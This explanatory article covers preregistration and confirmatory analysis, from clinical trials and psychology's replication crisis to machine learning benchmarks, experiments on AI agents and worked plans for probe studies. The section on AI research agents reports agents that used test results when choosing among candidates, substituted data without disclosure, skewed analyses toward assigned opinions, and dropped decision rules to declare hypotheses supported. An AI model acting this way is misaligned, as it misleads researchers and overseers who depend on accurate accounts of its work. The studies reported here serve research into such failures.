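# Pre-registration of confirmatory analyses in machine learning research

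## What is a preregistered confirmatory analysis, and what does it guard against?

A preregistered confirmatory analysis is a statistical test that researchers describe in full before they see the result, in a dated record that nobody can alter afterwards. This record, called a preregistration, states the hypothesis, the study design, the data, the calculation and the decision rule, which assigns each possible result a verdict such as "supported" or "not supported". Medicine adopted a form of preregistration for clinical trials around 2000, and psychology took it up in the 2010s after several well-known findings failed to replicate. A few machine learning researchers now use it too, in some cases to test claims about what happens inside neural networks.

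An analysis is confirmatory if the researcher fixed it in advance and ran it on data that played no part in choosing it, whether or not the result was favourable. It is exploratory if the researcher chose or changed it in the light of the data. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call these two activities prediction and postdiction. They describe research as a cycle in which researchers form an idea from old observations, test it on new ones, and form the next idea from whatever is odd in the new ones. Exploration is legitimate, and most hypotheses come from it. But judging a hypothesis on the data used to form it is a poor test, because a hypothesis built to fit the data will fit them whether or not it is true. Even honest researchers can make this mistake, because people who have seen a result tend to believe that they would have predicted it, or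 even that they did.

### Error rates and the choice of analysis

The usual statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if that assumption is true. Many fields call a result "significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect, and the researcher would have run the same single analysis whatever the data looked like, 5% of studies will give a significant result. This percentage is the test's false-positive rate. A 95% confidence interval has a similar guarantee. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

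Both percentages describe how a procedure would perform over many repetitions of the study, and that procedure includes how the researcher picks the analysis. Suppose someone runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise. Each has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With five analyses the chance is already 23%, and with 14 it passes one half. Selection makes confidence intervals even less reliable. If the true effect is zero and the researcher reports only intervals that exclude zero, every reported "95%" interval misses the true value.

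The Bonferroni correction is a simple fix when the number of tests is known. It divides the threshold by that number, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to 1 − 0.9975^20, about 4.9%. But a researcher who made choices during the study usually cannot say how many tests to count. These choices are called researcher degrees of freedom, and they include when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which measures to combine and which other variables to control for. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* gives an example in which five decisions with five defensible options each allow 5^5 = 3,125 different analyses of one dataset.

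Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the formula for independent tests overstates the chance that at least one of them gives a false positive. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated this chance by simulation, drawing 15,000 samples of pure noise for each scenario and counting how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. Testing two correlated outcomes and their average gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with about 14% for three independent tests. Adding ten participants per group whenever the first test was not significant gave 7.7%. Being free to control for gender in different ways gave 11.7%, and being free to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. Combining all four practices gave a false positive 60.7% of the time, nearly as often as running 20 independent tests.

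### How false positives reach print

Running many analyses and reporting the ones that reach significance is p-hacking. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who coined the term, recalled in *False-Positive Citations* (2018) that psychologists, themselves included, had all known the practice was wrong, but only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". In 2011 they demonstrated it with a deliberately absurd result. Students who had listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, according to their birth dates, almost a year and a half younger than students who had heard a different song (20.1 against 21.5 years, p = .040). The numbers were all true, but the first account of the study omitted a third song, a long list of other questions the students had answered, and checks for significance after roughly every ten participants. It also omitted that the result depended on adjusting for the age of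 each student's father, and that p was .33 without that adjustment.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a test's stated error rate can be wrong even without the deliberate search that the term "p-hacking" suggests. In their notation, T(y; φ) is a test computed on data y with analysis choices φ. In a preregistered test, φ is constant. A p-hacker computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), is the most common: the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.

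Running only one test does not keep the false positive rate at its nominal level if the researcher chooses that test after looking at the data. Suppose a theory would fit an effect among men or an effect among women. The researcher looks at both groups and tests only the one whose difference looks larger relative to the noise. If neither group has an effect, the test will still be significant whenever either group would have crossed the threshold, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. That is almost double the nominal 5%, even though the researcher acted in good faith.

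Gelman and Loken discuss two studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same psychology journal in 2013. One team took days 6 to 14 as the fertile period, compared them with all other days, and reported that fertile women wore more red or pink. The other team compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, left out the rest of the cycle, and reported opposite shifts in voting intention for single women and for women in relationships. Each set of choices is defensible, and each could have seemed like the only sensible one to researchers looking at that particular dataset. It may seem unfair to fault researchers for what they would have done with data they never had. Gelman and Loken accept that this is paradoxical, but reply that a p-value is by definition a statement about other data that might have occurred, so anyone who relies on one has already made the question relevant. This seems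 right, and it is the main reason why "we only ran one analysis" does not settle whether the p-value is valid.

Flexibility in the hypothesis causes a related problem. In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the acronym for "hypothesising after the results are known", which he defined as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. Nosek and colleagues describe a medical researcher who predicts that a treatment "will improve health", measures five outcomes, finds that one improved and decides that this was the outcome that mattered all along. If the treatment does nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance of such a success is 23%, as given above for five tests. In machine learning, HARKing can take the form of trying several ideas on a benchmark and writing up only the most promising one, as Bell and Kampman point out in *Perspectives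 on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021).

Selective publication can mislead readers even when every study is conducted properly, because it operates across studies. If 20 laboratories each run one planned test of an effect that does not exist, on average one will get a positive result at the 5% significance threshold. If only that laboratory publishes, readers see a well-conducted study and don't learn about the other 19. Nosek and colleagues note that the same problem arises when a single laboratory preregisters 20 attempts and gets one positive result, so preregistration doesn't protect readers unless the laboratory reports all 20.

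### From drug trials to journal review

Selective publication was the first of these problems that registration was meant to solve. A 1997 US law required the National Institutes of Health to create a public register of certain drug trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000, according to the registry's *History, Policies, and Laws*, but registration remained largely voluntary. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals would consider a new trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The editors reasoned that medical practice changes in response to many trials taken together, so a sponsor who conceals unfavourable trials distorts the evidence. Another US law, passed in 2007, required summary results for certain trials and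 introduced penalties of up to $10,000 a day.

The editors required a registry entry to give the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the eligibility criteria and the target number of subjects, but not a statistical analysis plan. Nosek and colleagues noted in 2017 that the standards for trials still did not require a comprehensive one.

Psychologists took up preregistration after a crisis in their own field. In 2011 a leading journal published nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one, students guessed the future position of an erotic picture correctly 53.1% of the time (p = .01). Bem had used generally accepted methods, but independent trials failed to reproduce his findings. That year, Simmons and colleagues proposed a remedy based mostly on disclosure, in which authors would decide in advance when to stop collecting data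 and then report every variable, condition and exclusion. Psychologists who preregister now also commit to their analysis in advance, posting the plan to a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which held more than 7,000 registrations by 2017.

In preregistration, the freeze, or lock, is the moment after which hypotheses, code, thresholds and data selection may change only through a recorded amendment. A deviation is any difference between the plan and what the researchers did. If the data already exist, the researchers can explore one part and keep the other as a sealed test set, which nobody opens until the frozen analysis is run on it once. If new data are easy to collect, they can also run the study again. Gelman and Loken describe a team, including Nosek, that found a large and significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement, then repeated the experiment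 under a fixed protocol before publishing. The team estimated that the repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it produced a p-value of .59.

In a registered report, authors submit the question, method and analysis plan to a journal for peer review before the results exist. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome. When the study is complete, reviewers check whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the results support their conclusions. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) stress in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* that editors may not reject the paper at that stage because of its results.

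The parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a prototype of the registered report at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, according to *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019). The psychologist Chris Chambers launched the modern version at the journal *Cortex* in 2013. Chambers (2019) counted three participating journals at the end of 2013 and 202 by 2019; Chambers (2021) put the number above 300. In June 2026 *Nature* opened the format to every discipline it covers and to some work that tests no hypothesis, such as large-scale data collection, as its publisher announced in *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026).

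The forms differ in what they guard against:

| Problem | Trial registration | Ordinary preregistration | Registered report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-hacking | Exposes a switch of primary outcome; leaves most analysis choices open | Exposes it, if the plan is specific and readers check it | The same, and reviewers can close gaps in the plan first |
| Forking paths | Little protection | Removes the choices that the plan settles | The same, with outside scrutiny of what the plan leaves open |
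| HARKing | Exposes a changed hypothesis or outcome | Exposes it | Exposes it; reviewers have already seen the hypothesis |
| Selective publication | Makes the trial's existence public | Makes the study's existence public, if the registry entry is public | The journal commits itself to publishing |

The conditions in the third column matter. If a plan omits the rule for excluding data, researchers can still choose that rule after seeing the data. Nosek and colleagues point out that a researcher could even preregister a cheat, such as trying a series of exclusion rules and stopping at the first that yields p < .05. Readers could detect this, but the p-value would still be worthless. They also warn that AsPredicted, a popular service for writing such plans, let users keep their forms private forever, so a researcher could complete many and show only the successful ones. Whether preregistration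 makes published findings more reliable in practice is a separate, empirical question.

None of these forms guards against a confound, a factor other than the claimed one that differs between the compared conditions and could produce the result. For example, a preregistered test might check whether a language model's internal state distinguishes true statements from false ones, using a dataset where the true statements happen to be longer. The test could succeed because of length alone, even though its stated error rate is correct, and it would succeed again on a sealed test set built the same way. Adversarial review is meant to find such faults by having people or AI models with access to the code and raw data try to refute the result.

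### Instruments for looking inside a network

The claims in that last example rest on activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model breaks text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for each piece. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to recover some property from these lists, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites each list as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They then label the features, often by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly.

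Other methods change the network's activations while it runs. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and observe how the output changes. In patching, they replace the activations from one input with those from another to find out which parts of the network carry the difference between the two. Researchers often use these methods to look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components thought to carry out a particular behaviour. To check a method, they can apply it to a computational null, a network known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as one with random weights, and see whether it falsely detects the mechanism there. They can also use a positive control, a planted effect of known size. The method has to detect this effect before researchers can treat its failure to find something else as evidence of absence.

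## Why is a held-out test set not enough?

To avoid judging a model on the data used to build it, machine learning researchers have long split their data into three parts. They fit candidate models on the training set, compare them on the validation set, and measure the error of the best one on the test set, which they are supposed to use only once. If they do use it only once, and if future data come from the same source, they get an unbiased estimate of how often that model will be wrong. This guarantee covers only one fixed model and one fixed way of scoring it.

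### Reusing the test set

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of test examples, n, and the number of models scored, k. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, start from a standard bound. If researchers fix all k models before looking at the test data, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured error rate lies within √(ln(2k/δ)/2n) of the true one. With 5,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.9 percentage points for one model and 3.3 points for 1,000 models. Scoring many models reduces precision only slightly because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm.

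The calculation no longer holds once researchers use earlier scores to design later models. Suppose a test set has 5,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 lists of answers chosen by coin flip. Each list scores close to 50%, as the bound predicts. The submitter then reverses every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 lists on each question. The combined list will score about 64% on this test set but about 50% on any new one. This is adaptive overfitting, in which the submitter uses information from the scores to fit a later submission to the particular test examples.

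*The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to keep a held-out set usable for many rounds by limiting how much information about it reaches the analyst. The analyst never sees the held-out data, but sends each question to an algorithm that computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and counts the question toward a fixed limit.

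Bertran and colleagues restrict feedback even further, using a method adapted from the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015. After each submission, the researcher learns only whether the new model beat the best so far. With 50 submissions, 5,000 examples and at most seven improvements, the margin of error grows from about 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. That increase is modest, given that every model may depend on the feedback to all the earlier ones.

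Most benchmarks have no such protection, yet they have held up better than the coin-flip example suggests. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies are short, consisting of a familiar architecture, a familiar training method and a few settings, which leaves little room to encode the quirks of a test set.

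They tested the idea with AI research agents, which are language models that write code, run it and decide what to try next. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. Another compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (the short pieces into which language models divide text), and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that prompt without access to the validation data. On eight tasks, models rebuilt from 32-token prompts largely matched the original performance. The researchers also gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, but this advantage disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the model.

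Some apparent overfitting may instead be caused by noisy evaluation. Earlier work on agents that enter machine learning competitions found that picking the final entry by its test score, rather than its validation score, would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) fixed the data splits, hid the labels from the agents and kept a separate set for choosing the final entry. Results then kept improving slightly between 24 and 72 hours of search, and the team attributes the earlier decline in results to noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. So reusing a test set can in principle do great damage, but it has usually done little in ordinary benchmark work.

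### Choices made around the test

A more common weakness is in how researchers decide what to test. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) lists the decisions that turn a broad question into a number: which outcome to predict, which data to filter out, which metric to report, which random seeds and settings to use, and which baseline to beat. Its example is predicting how far a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can reach an accuracy close to 100%, mainly because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. Both use the same dataset and the same form of model, but the first result sounds much more impressive.

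A researcher can try both versions of the task on the validation set, drop the one with the less impressive result, and use the test set only once, on the other. The test score then correctly estimates the chosen model's accuracy on the chosen task, but readers take it as an answer to the broader question of whether the spread of posts is predictable.

Random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data, raise a similar problem. Suppose a method's true accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten seeds will be about 1.5 points above the average. If the researcher uses the validation set to identify that seed, the test score is a fair estimate for that one trained model, but it exaggerates the method's advantage over a baseline trained once. Baselines also often get less tuning, and Bell and Kampman note that changes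 in such settings often account for reported gains, rather than the claimed innovation. Claims about network internals have the same weakness, because held-out accuracy fairly measures a finished probe but doesn't account for the search through layers, datasets and labels that led to it.

### Experiments on AI agents

In some studies there is nothing to hold out. Researchers increasingly treat language models as participants in behavioural experiments, giving them economic games or moral dilemmas and recording how they respond. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that such a study has no test set, because the experiment is itself the evaluation, and no standard protocol, because researchers write the prompts specially for each study. Her catalogue of researcher degrees of freedom has 31 entries in seven groups:

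| Stage | What a researcher can vary after seeing results |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Model family and version; sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls randomness; limits on tokens, turns or time; base or fine-tuned model |
| Surroundings | Memory; tools; placement of instructions; number and roles of agents; timing and batching of requests |
| Prompt | Wording; examples; length of context; retrieved documents; order of instructions |
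| Design | Tasks; stimuli; number of responses per condition |
| Responses | Parsing and coding rules; treatment of refusals; criteria for a valid answer; retries |
| Analysis | Outcome measure; method of aggregation; statistical test; control variables; number of metrics tried; exclusions |
| Reporting | Which models and prompts appear; whether exploratory findings appear as predictions; whether pilot studies appear at all |

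Many of these choices have no natural default, and each one multiplies the number of possible specifications. Vaccaro shows how much the choices can matter with a simulation of anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their next estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 specifications. For each, she computed an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it attracts the estimate. Human studies typically give values between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' values ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

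A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, each from a defensible experiment. Testing several models does little to prevent this if the researcher chooses which ones to report. Nine models contain 84 possible trios, and a paper on any one trio could present agreement among its models as a robustness check. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor. Some of the spread in results may well be real, since models differ and a distant anchor need not act like a near one, but a paper that follows a single path hides that variation too.

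Such a search is likely to go further when experiments are easy to rerun. Vaccaro compares three styles of research. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but each new attempt requires recruiting and paying participants and getting ethical approval. Conventional benchmarks are easy to rerun, but shared test sets and metrics limit what a researcher can vary. Experiments on AI agents are also easy to rerun, and they leave nearly every choice open.

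Horton and colleagues (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the low cost. When an experiment takes $1 and 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. But the same figures are a good reason to preregister. At that price, 20 tests on pure noise take ten minutes and $20, and they have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Discarded prompts usually leave no trace outside the researcher's own logs, whereas discarded attempts with human participants leave traces in budgets, ethics files and colleagues' memories. The final paper therefore looks just like one whose author ran a single experiment. Vaccaro notes that publishing the code does not solve this, because it lets others rerun the attempt that worked without showing them the ones that didn't.

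Her proposed template asks researchers to record, before collecting data:

- the exact model version (a dated identifier, or a checkpoint hash for a downloadable model), the access date, all sampling settings, and limits on tokens, time and retries;
- every prompt word for word, including system messages and examples;
- the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, plus the version and prompt of any model used as a judge;
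- what will happen to refused, malformed or filtered responses;
- the history of pilot testing, including how many prompts and which models the researchers tried;
- every model and prompt variant in any planned robustness check, with a commitment to report them all.

The template also allows designs that adapt to early results, if the researcher writes the rule beforehand. For example, the plan may call for harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. The pilot history is the most useful addition. Someone who tried 15 prompts and registered the one that gave the expected pattern has a much weaker confirmatory test than someone who registered the first prompt they wrote, and an ordinary preregistration would not distinguish the two cases.

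Researchers must attest that data collection has not begun, but nobody else can easily check this. A researcher can privately query a released model, see the results and then register them as a prediction. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) therefore suggest running the confirmatory analysis on a model that does not exist yet. The researcher registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the procedure on the first qualifying model to be released.

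They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models classified peer reviews from 2020 as AI-generated or not, and the true share of AI-generated reviews was presumably zero. In the second, models chose which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the later day half the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings, a configuration that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They also preregistered the experiment, and six of seven false effects did not recur on the first eligible model released afterwards.

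Seven cases on one new model are few, and the threshold for a false effect was low. On the diary task it was 53%, which random guessing on 100 pairs of days would reach about 31% of the time, so some of the vanished effects were probably luck, though luck is part of what a p-hacker exploits. The remaining quarter or so of cases show that waiting for the next model will not help if a leading prompt biases every model in the same direction.

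### AI agents as researchers

AI agents now also carry out research and choose the analyses, so it matters whether they too search for favourable results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that run machine learning projects from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system scores several experiments and picks the best. The researchers gave each system five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results, then reversed the order of the test results only. A system that ignored the test set would have kept its choice. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation results in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 did so in 31.5%, down from 82%, and chose the candidate with the worst training and validation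 results in 49%, up from 0%.

The team found no sign that either system had trained on test data or deliberately picked flattering metrics. The systems did sometimes replace the supplied dataset with a subset or synthetic data without saying so in the paper. Such faults are hard to detect from the paper alone. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers detected four kinds of fault with 51% accuracy, no better than guessing. One that also had the logs and code reached 74%, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

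These results concern 2025 systems whose designers had let the scoring step see test results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports more favourable results from two case studies. Its reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Of 11 survey respondents, 7 had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to establish how common such restraint is.

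An agent's starting beliefs can also influence its analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but opposing opinions, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. When the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the two camps was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the team shuffled the data to remove any real link. The camps' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents explored, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report.

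Reading the reports would not have exposed this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them, and a majority of a three-person expert panel agreed for 31 of the 40 reports sampled. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The low cost can also help a sceptic. For about $100, Miao and colleagues collected thousands of acceptable analyses of the immigration question, which showed how unusual any single reported result was.

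Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question and got a different result. Giving agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. The agents were newer models and did not have to pick one result out of 100, and either difference might explain the disagreement. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results did change the verdicts. Given that instruction, Claude Code left out its decision rule rather than loosening it. The share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same.

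Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested agents that started without a decision rule. Four agents received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether they could beat a simple forecast based on the historical average. In 110 datasets with no signal, the agents claimed success in 16% to 44% of cases, while a conventional test corrected for multiple comparisons gave a false positive in 8%.

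Liu then told the three commercial agents to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every specification they had tried. False positives fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real signals. In datasets with a weak but genuine predictor, Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%. A conventional test with a 1% false positive rate would have detected about 25% of these predictors, so Sol detected far fewer than it could have. The instruction set a threshold but did not name a test, so each agent had to decide how to correct for its own search.

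## How is a confirmatory design fixed after exploratory work?

Before anyone opens the data, a confirmatory plan fixes the kind of choice that Liu's agents had to make for themselves. The plan usually starts from an exploratory finding, and much of the work is narrowing that finding to a claim that one calculation can settle.

### From a finding to one claim

In a hypothetical example, researchers suspect that a language model's activations show whether the sentence it has just read is true. They train probes on one set of sentences and test the probes on 200 others, half of which are true. They try every combination of 26 layers, four token positions and three regularisers (settings that limit the size of a probe's weights), 312 in total. The best probe classifies 61% of the test sentences correctly.

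A probe that only guesses would average 50% on 200 items, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The best of 312 independent guessers would typically land about 2.9 standard deviations above that, at about 60%. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to give similar answers, so the best chance result here would probably be a little lower, but 61% is still weak evidence. The researchers pick this one combination, keep its trained weights and write a plan:

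| Decision | What the plan fixes |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The probe at layer 17, last token, middle regulariser, can tell new true sentences from new false ones |
| Measured quantity | Share of sentences classified correctly |
| Comparison | 50%, with true and false sentences alike in length and subject |
| Smallest effect that matters | 55% accuracy |
| Data | 1,000 new sentences, half of them true, written after the freeze |
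| Exclusions | Sentences whose truth two fact-checkers dispute, replaced before the probe runs |
| Number of tests | One, so no correction |
| Positive control | The method must find a planted signal of threshold size in at least 15 of 20 trials before the data are opened |
| Verdict | Depends on where the 95% interval lies relative to 55%; undefined if an audit finds more than 5% of labels wrong |

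The claim in this plan is necessarily far narrower than the original suspicion. Lakens and DeBruine (2020), in *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable*, illustrate the problem with a broad claim using one of DeBruine's early studies. She had predicted that people would behave more generously towards those who look like them. Participants played a money game with partners whose photographs she had blended with either the participant's own face or a stranger's. They trusted partners who resembled them more, but did not repay those partners' trust more often. DeBruine concluded that resemblance can increase prosocial behaviour, but she had not said beforehand whether an effect on one measure would be enough to support her prediction.

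Lakens and DeBruine propose writing each prediction as a file that a computer can evaluate. The file specifies the analysis, the number to extract, the value to compare it with and the logical rule that combines the comparisons. Researchers therefore have to define vague terms such as "more generous". In their draft, *machine readable*, they add that anyone who cannot write down which results would support or falsify a prediction is probably not ready to test it and should continue exploring.

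Researchers should choose the comparison as carefully as the claim, and pick the one most likely to refute it. In the example, this means removing differences in length and subject that a probe could exploit. A comparison that the claim cannot fail is useless, however strict its threshold. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical bars for judging whether an explanation of a small neural network was correct. One measured how closely the explanation matched the network's weights, but McCann had built the explanation from those weights, so the error was zero by construction. Two others compared the measured effects of disabling components with predictions from a method mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements. The explanation could fail only the fourth bar, which tested behaviour, and it did, with an error 1.74 times the limit. McCann points this out, but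 a reader who saw only "three of four preregistered bars passed" would be misled.

### A verdict for every outcome

Researchers have to choose the smallest effect that matters by judgement, since no statistical formula supplies it. They can then use it as a threshold to assign a verdict to every possible result. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) uses four verdicts. A prediction is corroborated if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, falsified if the whole interval lies below it, inconclusive if the interval straddles it, and undefined if the data cannot support the required comparison.

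The table applies this rule to three possible results of the constructed example. The last column shows the rule from Lakens and DeBruine's worked example. Under that rule, a prediction is corroborated if the interval excludes zero effect and is not entirely below the smallest effect that matters.

| Observed accuracy | 95% interval | Richards's rule | Lakens and DeBruine's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
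| 60% | 57.0% to 63.0% | Corroborated | Corroborated |
| 56% | 52.9% to 59.1% | Inconclusive | Corroborated |
| 51% | 47.9% to 54.1% | Falsified | Falsified |

The middle row shows why the rule should be chosen in advance. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce an accuracy of 56% on 1,000 items (p < 0.001), and 56% exceeds the threshold of 55%, so many papers would report it as a success. But the true accuracy could easily be 53%, which the researchers had already said was too low to matter. Lakens and DeBruine's rule suits the claim that an effect exists, and Richards's suits the claim that it is at least a certain size. Either rule is reasonable, but only if the researcher chooses it before seeing the result.

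Lakens and DeBruine apply "falsified" only to the statistical prediction, since the fault may be in the theory or in any of the assumptions that link the theory to the measurement. In the example, a result of 51% would refute the claim about one frozen probe, but a different probe might still find the information.

Good plans in machine learning assign a verdict to every possible outcome. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), which tests automated decision-makers in a video game and a conveyor simulator, sets numerical criteria for failure and strong success and counts every other result as partial success. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has a pass, a "clean negative" and a residual verdict, which must be reported with the condition that prevented a clear answer and what would remove that condition.

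Rules for judging predictions are hardest to keep when a result nearly meets its threshold. *LawKAN* (2026), a paper on network layers with a mathematical law built in, lists verdicts on 130 predictions written before the experiments. Of these, 83 met their threshold, 29 were wrong, and 14 went in the predicted direction but fell short. The other four were inconclusive, withdrawn or never triggered. Counting the 14 near misses as successes would have raised the success rate from 64% to 75%.

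An inconclusive verdict can be useful too. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a model of robot movement. The rule for one comparison returned "cannot be settled at this budget", but a rule registered later, for longer training runs, gave a clear answer. Without the first rule, the early runs could easily have been read as a failed reproduction.

To allow for an undefined verdict, a design needs a check on the experiment itself before anyone looks at whether the results support the hypothesis. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of how language models turn written theories into code, puts this check first because a corrupted run can produce numbers that look just like a null result. Such checks can be too strict. One of them allowed each run to start only once, and it failed because a timeout in an unrelated file check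 had forced three restarts, even though all 320 samples were valid.

The same plan also fixed the sentences that the authors could write under each outcome. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) also fixed its wording this way, and ruled out lowering a threshold or adding random seeds once data had come in. Three of its early tests failed, and the authors used each failure to design the next stage. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports reaching two branches of its plan that its authors admit they would have preferred to avoid. One ended work on a predictor, and the other stopped a planned experiment from launching.

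### Sample size, seeds and multiple tests

With 1,000 items, the probe in the example must answer at least 581 correctly for the hypothesis to be corroborated, and 519 or fewer correct answers falsify it. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% has about a 90% chance of reaching 581. If the probe is only guessing, the chance of falsification is about 89%. If the researchers had used a new set of only 200 items, a probe with a true accuracy of 60% would have had only about a 31% chance of corroboration, and otherwise the result would most likely have been inconclusive.

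The 61% from the exploratory stage is probably too high to use in this calculation because it is the highest of 312 scores. PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews study plans independently of journals, warns of a similar bias in published effects and tells authors to base the calculation on the lowest available or meaningful estimate. It accepts pilot studies, but the planned study must be able to answer the question without them.

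Some plans guard against favourable results that arise by chance. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) required at least 200 items for any reported comparison. It also required results in the direction registered as favourable to be replicated on new items before being reported, but unfavourable results needed no replication. This asymmetry makes false successes rarer, but also makes some real ones look weaker or disappear.

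Random seeds that influenced the design should not be reused to confirm it. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* therefore assigned separate ranges of seeds to design, training and evaluation. The number of seeds must also be fixed in advance, because adding seeds until the average crosses a threshold is the same mistake as adding participants until p falls below 0.05.

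A plan with several tests must specify how to combine their results. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) studied whether language models, like young children, tend to attach a new word to an object that has no name yet. A pilot on one text-only model suggested the opposite, because naming an object made the model more likely to repeat the name. Cacioli registered four hypotheses and then trained 45 new models, five for each of nine combinations of model size and training length. Each hypothesis had to hold in all nine combinations.

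A rule of this kind needs no correction for the nine tests, because chance would rarely produce nine false positives together, but it makes real effects easier to miss. If each test has a 90% chance of detecting an effect and the tests are independent, all nine succeed only 39% of the time. Cacioli's effects were mostly large enough to pass. The repetition effect appeared in all nine groups. Another hypothesis was that the effect would grow with every further repetition in more than half of the item-and-model pairs. This held in eight groups, but in the ninth the share was 12 of 25, or 48%.

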